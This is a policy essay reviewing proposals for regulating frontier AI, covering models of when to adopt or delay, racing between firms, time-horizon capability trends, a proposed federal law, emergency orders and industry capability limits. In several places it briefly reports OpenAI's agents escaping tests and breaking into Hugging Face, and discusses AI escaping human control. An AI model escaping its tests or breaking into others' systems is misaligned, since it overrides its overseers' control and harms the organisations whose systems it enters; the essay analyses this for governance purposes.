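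Using frontier AI also reveals some of its dangers, such as ways around safeguards. A company that runs the AI model on its own computers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If the company publishes the model file, adoption is permanent, which makes the case for testing first much stronger.

A rare catastrophe might come without useful warning. If AI can escape human control only above a certain level of ability, regulators would learn little about what happens above that level from years of safe use below it. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that every year without a disaster is evidence of safety would then make regulators too confident. Gans's model has a different problem, since a government cannot reverse adoption if the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself.

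Koh and Sanguanmoo think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training large AI models now looks premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them up. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was a useful warning about agents escaping from tests, but it is unclear how much it should change estimates of the chance of something far worse. For dangers like these, a delay is worthwhile mainly if researchers use it for secure testing and safety work.

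### Competitors and countries outside the rule

Most of these models have a single decision-maker or a rule that covers everyone who could cause the harm. Competition between companies under the same rule weakens some of the results. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap could still restrain each company, but a company that discovered a danger might keep expanding for fear of losing customers. The regulator would then no longer benefit from what the company knew.

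Gan (2026) asks in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under a common rule. In the model, three companies compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning it. A catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three, but each company considers only part of the danger its own speed creates.

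| Who slows down | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody, and development takes 18 months | 75 percent |
| One company | 57 percent |
| All three, and development takes 69 months | 6 percent |

The common rule in the last row would maximize the companies' joint payoff, so it leaves out what customers lose by waiting. The model also does not prove that competition causes the current pace, because Gan chose the strength of the competition to reproduce the 18 months. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 to 21 percentage points. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits, would not slow the race because each company could still choose its own speed.

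A company with a lead may still have some room to pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a strategy for two firms in which the firm behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond the currently safe level, then pauses until either the safe level reaches its own or its rival catches up.

Rival countries are a harder problem because a government cannot impose its rule on them. In the earlier example of permanent adoption, waiting for information was worth $4 million more than allowing the technology at once. But if a rival country adopts the technology immediately, any damage crosses the border, and adoption at home would add nothing to it, then the government faces the same damage whatever it does. By waiting, it only loses the first year's $10 million in benefits.

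Few real cases are that extreme, since a country that slows down at least reduces the danger from its own companies. Gan's 12-month limit accounts for a rival but treats the rival's progress as fixed. The rival might instead speed up by copying the leader's work, or cause the catastrophe itself while the leader waits.

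## Rule structures proposed for frontier AI

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would let rules for frontier AI change with the technology. Most leave the details to a regulator that can update them, and many add outside checks on developers or a way to stop a dangerous model quickly. American experience with drones supports collecting information early and checking that companies keep their promises. But it is a poor guide to how long a government can wait, because AI is improving much faster than drones did and developers don't need permission to build it.

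### How far the drone case carries over

| | Commercial drones | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without a rule | Companies could not fly | Companies can build models and usually release them |
| Pace of change | Parts and sensors improved over years | Length of task AI can complete doubles in about 3.6 months |
| Number of companies | Thousands | A handful |
| Where an accident does harm | Near the flight path | Potentially anywhere with an internet connection |
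| Undoing a decision | The FAA can ground the drone | The developer can withdraw a model, but not a published model file |
| Measuring safety | Collisions per flight, given enough flights | No agreed measure, and no record of the worst risks |

Drone companies wanted the FAA to finish its rules because commercial flights were generally prohibited without them. AI developers can keep operating while an agency writes a rule, so those that dislike the rule gain from delaying it. A procedure with many chances to object will therefore probably delay AI rules more than drone rules.

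METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures pace by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long skilled people need for the same task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Congress allowed the FAA 16 months between the proposed and final rules for BVLOS flights. If METR's trend held for that long, the growth would be:

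**2^(16 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 22-fold**

The best public models now manage tasks that take up to 27 hours, so by the time the rule was final they would manage tasks of nearly 600 hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work. Over four years, the average rulemaking time in GAO's 2009 study, the length of tasks they can manage would grow about 10,000-fold. An agency that takes four years to write an AI rule has to forecast that far ahead, even though nobody should trust a forecast that long.

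The doubling time is more reliable than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. That would put the growth over 16 months between about 16-fold and 31-fold. But a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths 2.3 times too long or too short. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) used measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimates for the rest.

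The trend is also based mostly on software tasks, many of which a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds faster progress since 2024, but perhaps not on tasks that are hard to check. Hacking is similar to the tasks METR measures, so rules about it will probably go out of date sooner than most.

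Having few developers makes regulation easier. The FAA processed thousands of similar requests, whereas an abandoned federal plan to make AI developers report on their most advanced models would have affected about five companies (Winter and Bullock, 2026, *Radical Optionality*). A regulator could get to know each company well, but it could still repeat two of the FAA's mistakes that had little to do with drones. The FAA granted exemptions without checking that companies followed the conditions, and it collected flight data for years without analysing much of it.

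### Definitions and standards that a regulator can update

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a federal law that combines several rule designs. The law would cover developers that use at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The table compares the main designs in this and other proposals.

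| Design | Who decides | How fast it can change | Protection against abuse or capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions an agency can update | Agency, within limits set by the legislature | As fast as the agency can make a rule | Narrow powers and oversight by elected officials |
| Standards reset on a fixed cycle | Regulator, after hearing from developers and researchers | Once per cycle | Protection cannot fall from one cycle to the next |
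| Faster, repeated rulemaking | Agency | Faster than now, with regular updates | Agency can postpone dealing with industry's objections |
| Accredited private auditors | Auditors check compliance, and the regulator decides on penalties | As soon as auditors adopt new tests | Rotation, limits on income from one client, and government inspections |
| Emergency orders | Senior official, then a court | Immediately | Order lapses unless the government goes to court |
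| Expiry dates | Legislature | At expiry, or sooner by a new law | Legislature must vote to keep the rules |

Winter and Bullock want agencies to define which models a law covers, and they use SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, to show why. The bill would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model. That figure leaves out earlier research, so it understates R1's cost, but if the bill had become law, California would still have needed a new one to cover such models.

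An agency can update a definition faster than a legislature only if the agency's procedure is fast. California enacted SB 53 much faster than federal agencies finish an average rule. A law that lets an agency update a definition would therefore need to provide a quick procedure for doing so, as the EU did for its compute threshold. Winter and Bullock think legislators added the $100 million threshold to reassure start-ups that the bill would not reach them. A definition that an agency can change gives start-ups less of that reassurance.

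ARI would require developers to write safety frameworks, as several states do, but the frameworks would have to meet minimum federal standards. The frameworks would cover biological, nuclear and similar weapons, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, the developer would explain how it tests for it, why those tests are good enough and what result would make it act. The regulator would update the standards on a fixed schedule, using developers' research, government tests and inspection findings.

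ARI does not specify how long the update cycle should be. If METR's trend continued, AI could manage tasks ten times as long after even a one-year cycle. ARI recognizes that automated research could speed up AI progress too much for the cycle to keep up, so it also wants quarterly reports on how much of a developer's research AI is doing. Developers would have to report any major change within four business days.

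Under ARI's plan, the standards could never become less protective. This would limit lobbying for weaker rules, but it could also preserve mistakes. If an expensive test detected nothing, the regulator could drop it only if safety did not fall, which is hard to show without a good measure of safety. The regulator could add new areas of risk but not remove any. ARI also wants the regulator to consider raising the standards for everyone when one developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard. A company might then hide a costly safeguard to avoid being required to keep it, or publicize one that its rivals would struggle to match.

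### Faster rulemaking

In *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025) blame slow rulemaking partly on companies that use public comments to obstruct it. They cite a comment campaign that broadband companies secretly organized. They also cite a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for not considering comments that companies, states and trade associations had coordinated.

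Under one proposal, rules would provide for regular updates, and agencies could put off companies' objections until a later round, when there is more evidence. Congress would have to change the law to allow this delay, because courts can now strike down a rule if the agency ignores serious comments.

This approach would have let the FAA allow the easier BVLOS flights first. But the agency could also have put off answering pilots' objections to the right-of-way rule, and a collision could have happened in the meantime. Delay is safer when an objection concerns costs, which the agency can reduce in the next round, than when it concerns deaths.

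Cohen and colleagues also propose "policy sandboxes", in which a regulator would try out stricter oversight. It might, for example, ask some developers for weekly incident reports and others for monthly ones before deciding what to require of everyone. Congress would have to authorize these experiments, and agencies could not hand control of them to private contractors or industry committees.

Updating rules often would require more expert staff. In *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, published in The Regulatory Review, John Nay and Troy Paredes of the AI company Norm Ai recommend that agencies hire more engineers and use AI for a first check of applications. AI could save the most time on routine applications, but a frontier AI regulator would have few of those.

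### Private auditors

ARI would start with government inspectors, because it thinks there is no healthy market of private auditors yet. Once enough auditors qualified, each developer would choose one for each area of risk to work alongside the government. Later, the developer would choose one auditor and the government would assign another. The government would still carry out some inspections, and it alone would judge whether a developer's framework met the federal standards.

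Developers would pay the auditors through a fund run by the regulator. Auditors would have to rotate, and ARI would cap the share of revenue an auditor could get from any one developer. A low cap would be hard to set in such a small market, since an auditor that worked equally for five developers and nobody else would get 20 percent of its revenue from each. Having the government assign one auditor would probably help more, because the developer could not replace an auditor it found too strict. A marked difference between two auditors' findings would also lead to a review.

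Auditors also need to be able to publish their evidence. Anthropic gave METR extensive access so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Newsroom America, METR said AI might be making progress there about twice as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and which findings depended on them, but outsiders still can't check its reasoning.

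Government inspectors could demand the evidence and check an auditor's conclusions. The public would see little of that evidence, because ARI would keep most reports on automated research confidential.

### Emergency orders and expiry dates

Under ARI's plan, a senior official could immediately order a company to stop developing, using or releasing a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To extend it, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or imminent. If the plan had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department would have had to go to court by Monday, June 15, to keep its Friday evening order against Anthropic in force. The actual restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

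The order would stay in force while the court considered the government's request, up to a fixed time limit. ARI doesn't specify that limit either, although it would matter a great deal to a company whose main product was off the market.

Winter and Bullock leave new emergency powers out of their proposal because a government could use them against its opponents. They point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company over a contract negotiation. This danger is serious, but officials can also misuse the powers they already have, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic less than two months after Winter and Bullock published their essay. A new law with a short deadline and a court hearing would be safer, as long as it also prevented officials from using the existing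 powers for the same purpose.

ARI wants the whole law to expire after nine years unless Congress renews it, and wants the GAO to review it before then. Cohen and colleagues oppose having individual rules expire automatically when an agency has not updated them, because they think this would slow agencies down further.

The effect of letting a rule expire depends on whether the activity is allowed without it. If Part 107 expired, companies would have to stop flying drones, so they would press the government to renew it. If an AI law expired, developers would be free of its duties, so those that disliked it would only need Congress to do nothing. Inaction is likely, since by Winter and Bullock's count only 27 of the bills Congress passed in 2023 became law. ARI's plan reduces the risk by leaving state laws in place. A compulsory review without automatic expiry would probably bring most of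 the same benefit with less risk.

### Building capacity before writing rules

Winter and Bullock would hold back from heavy regulation for now and give the government the means to regulate well later. They start from four assumptions:

- AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it.
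- A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight.
- Building a competent regulator takes years.

If these are right, a government that waits for proof of danger will not have time to hire and train people. But detailed rules written now would probably be wrong.

The proposed rules would have developers report confidentially to a federal agency about their safety tests and security, and publish the less sensitive information. The law would protect employees who reported a serious danger even if their company had done nothing illegal. The government would also test models, set security standards to prevent theft, and pay enough to attract experts. Congress would not override state laws until it had decided what should replace them.

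The plan is "radical" because of its budget. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit, because even a 5 percent chance of making AI's arrival go better would be worth the money. But that argument would justify almost any measure that might help, so it does little to help governments choose between them.

The least burdensome parts of the plan seem clearly worthwhile. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule for frontier developers, and none of the companies it would have covered objected to the basic idea. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly wanted changes to what they would report, how often they would report it, and how the government would protect the information. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, so a reporting requirement set by statute would be more durable.

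The plan's main weakness is that it doesn't define when preparation should give way to regulation. Winter and Bullock would accept substantive rules once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They wrote this before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that incident was enough to justify such rules. As a partial solution, they suggest passing rules that take effect only under stated conditions. A law could, for example, require outside testing of every new frontier model once an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Legislators would have to agree on the condition in advance, when they are under less pressure.

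### When voluntary rules become binding

A government can also start with voluntary rules, which are quicker to introduce. Liu describes one example, the 2014 cybersecurity guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which became compulsory for federal agencies through existing audits and budgets.

Federal agencies already had officials responsible for security and annual audits by inspectors general. In 2016 the government reorganized the audit questions around NIST's cybersecurity framework. In 2017 it required agencies to use the framework, and an executive order and memorandum gave them 90 days to explain how they were doing so. Agencies that did badly risked losing part of their technology budgets. Ohio, Utah and several other states later gave companies a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if they followed a recognized standard such as NIST's.

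President Obama's 2012 privacy plan, the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, needed a new law. In 2015 his administration drafted a bill that would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the plan. Companies complained that the bill would obstruct innovation, advocacy groups that it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws, and nobody in Congress sponsored it.

The government could require AI developers to pass an audit before selling to federal agencies. But its influence as a buyer is limited, and the NIST framework is still voluntary for most private companies that run critical infrastructure.

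Protection from lawsuits might persuade more developers to follow voluntary AI standards, and states could offer it without waiting for Congress. ARI rejects this approach. Under its plan, no audit result would protect a developer from liability. This position is understandable because a careless audit could otherwise block compensation for victims, but it gives up one of the few incentives that have worked outside government.

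### Limits on the pace of development

Some people want to limit how capable AI becomes, in addition to regulating how developers manage it, partly because much more capable AI might arrive soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan used, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If so, a rule that agencies started now and finished in the average time would come about three years too late.

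On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* explains that they want to continue building smarter AI while keeping people in control. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but they would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. In 2023, Altman and Brockman were much more doubtful about stopping superintelligence, arguing with Ilya Sutskever in *Governance of superintelligence* that this would require something like a global surveillance regime.

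Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's new proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or the penalty for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks it amounts to no limits. That goes a little too far, since a government could supply the missing parts. But the proposal could not restrain a company that wanted to go faster, which is the problem it is supposed to solve. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and it says its own pause in September hurt its competitive position.

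OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already called for common measurements in September. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one called perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It measures how well a model predicts text:

**Perplexity = exp(−average log of the probability the model gave to each correct token)**

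Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and a lower score means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. If the probability rises to 1 in 4, the perplexity falls to 4. A limit on capability would therefore set a minimum perplexity.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives Anthropic's scores and offers to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

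The point about reinforcement learning seems the most serious, because a company at the limit could keep making its model better at hacking without improving its predictions. Using several measures, and stopping at whichever limit the company reached first, would make this harder. Altman and Brockman also suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is closer to the danger than perplexity is, although it is harder to measure.

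An agreement between companies would not bind rival countries. Winter and Bullock describe Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's suggestion that a coalition of democracies control the AI supply chain. He wanted to spread the benefits of AI and promote democracy, but such control could also let the coalition slow down for longer before others caught up.

### Resilience and the case against early rules

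In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will determine how fast it changes society. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Resilience protects even against people who ignore the rules. A hospital that repairs its software and keeps backups is safer from any attacker, including one using a foreign model that no American or European law covers. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* similarly recommends that where companies may get around a rule, regulators should prepare to cope with the harm as well as try to prevent it.

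But some harms don't depend on how quickly organizations adopt AI. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without anyone there choosing to use them. Slow organizations also take longer to repair their software. Resilience is therefore a good reason not to rely on pace limits alone, but not a strong enough reason to reject them.

Early rules can also help large companies keep out smaller ones. Suppose that audits, reports and safety staff cost each developer $10 million a year. That would equal 10 percent of training spending for a company that spends $100 million, the minimum for coverage under ARI's plan, but only 0.1 percent for one that spends $10 billion. Smaller companies would be exempt, but they would have a reason to keep their spending below the threshold. A limit on capability could have the opposite effect by holding back the leaders while others caught up, unless only the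 leaders could afford to show that their safeguards were good enough for them to exceed it.

Another objection is that early rules lock in ideas that turn out to be wrong. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. The danger is greatest for rules that require a particular test or safeguard, because companies may have to keep using it after better ones exist. Reporting duties are less risky because regulators can learn from reports even if they were worried about the wrong thing when they required them.
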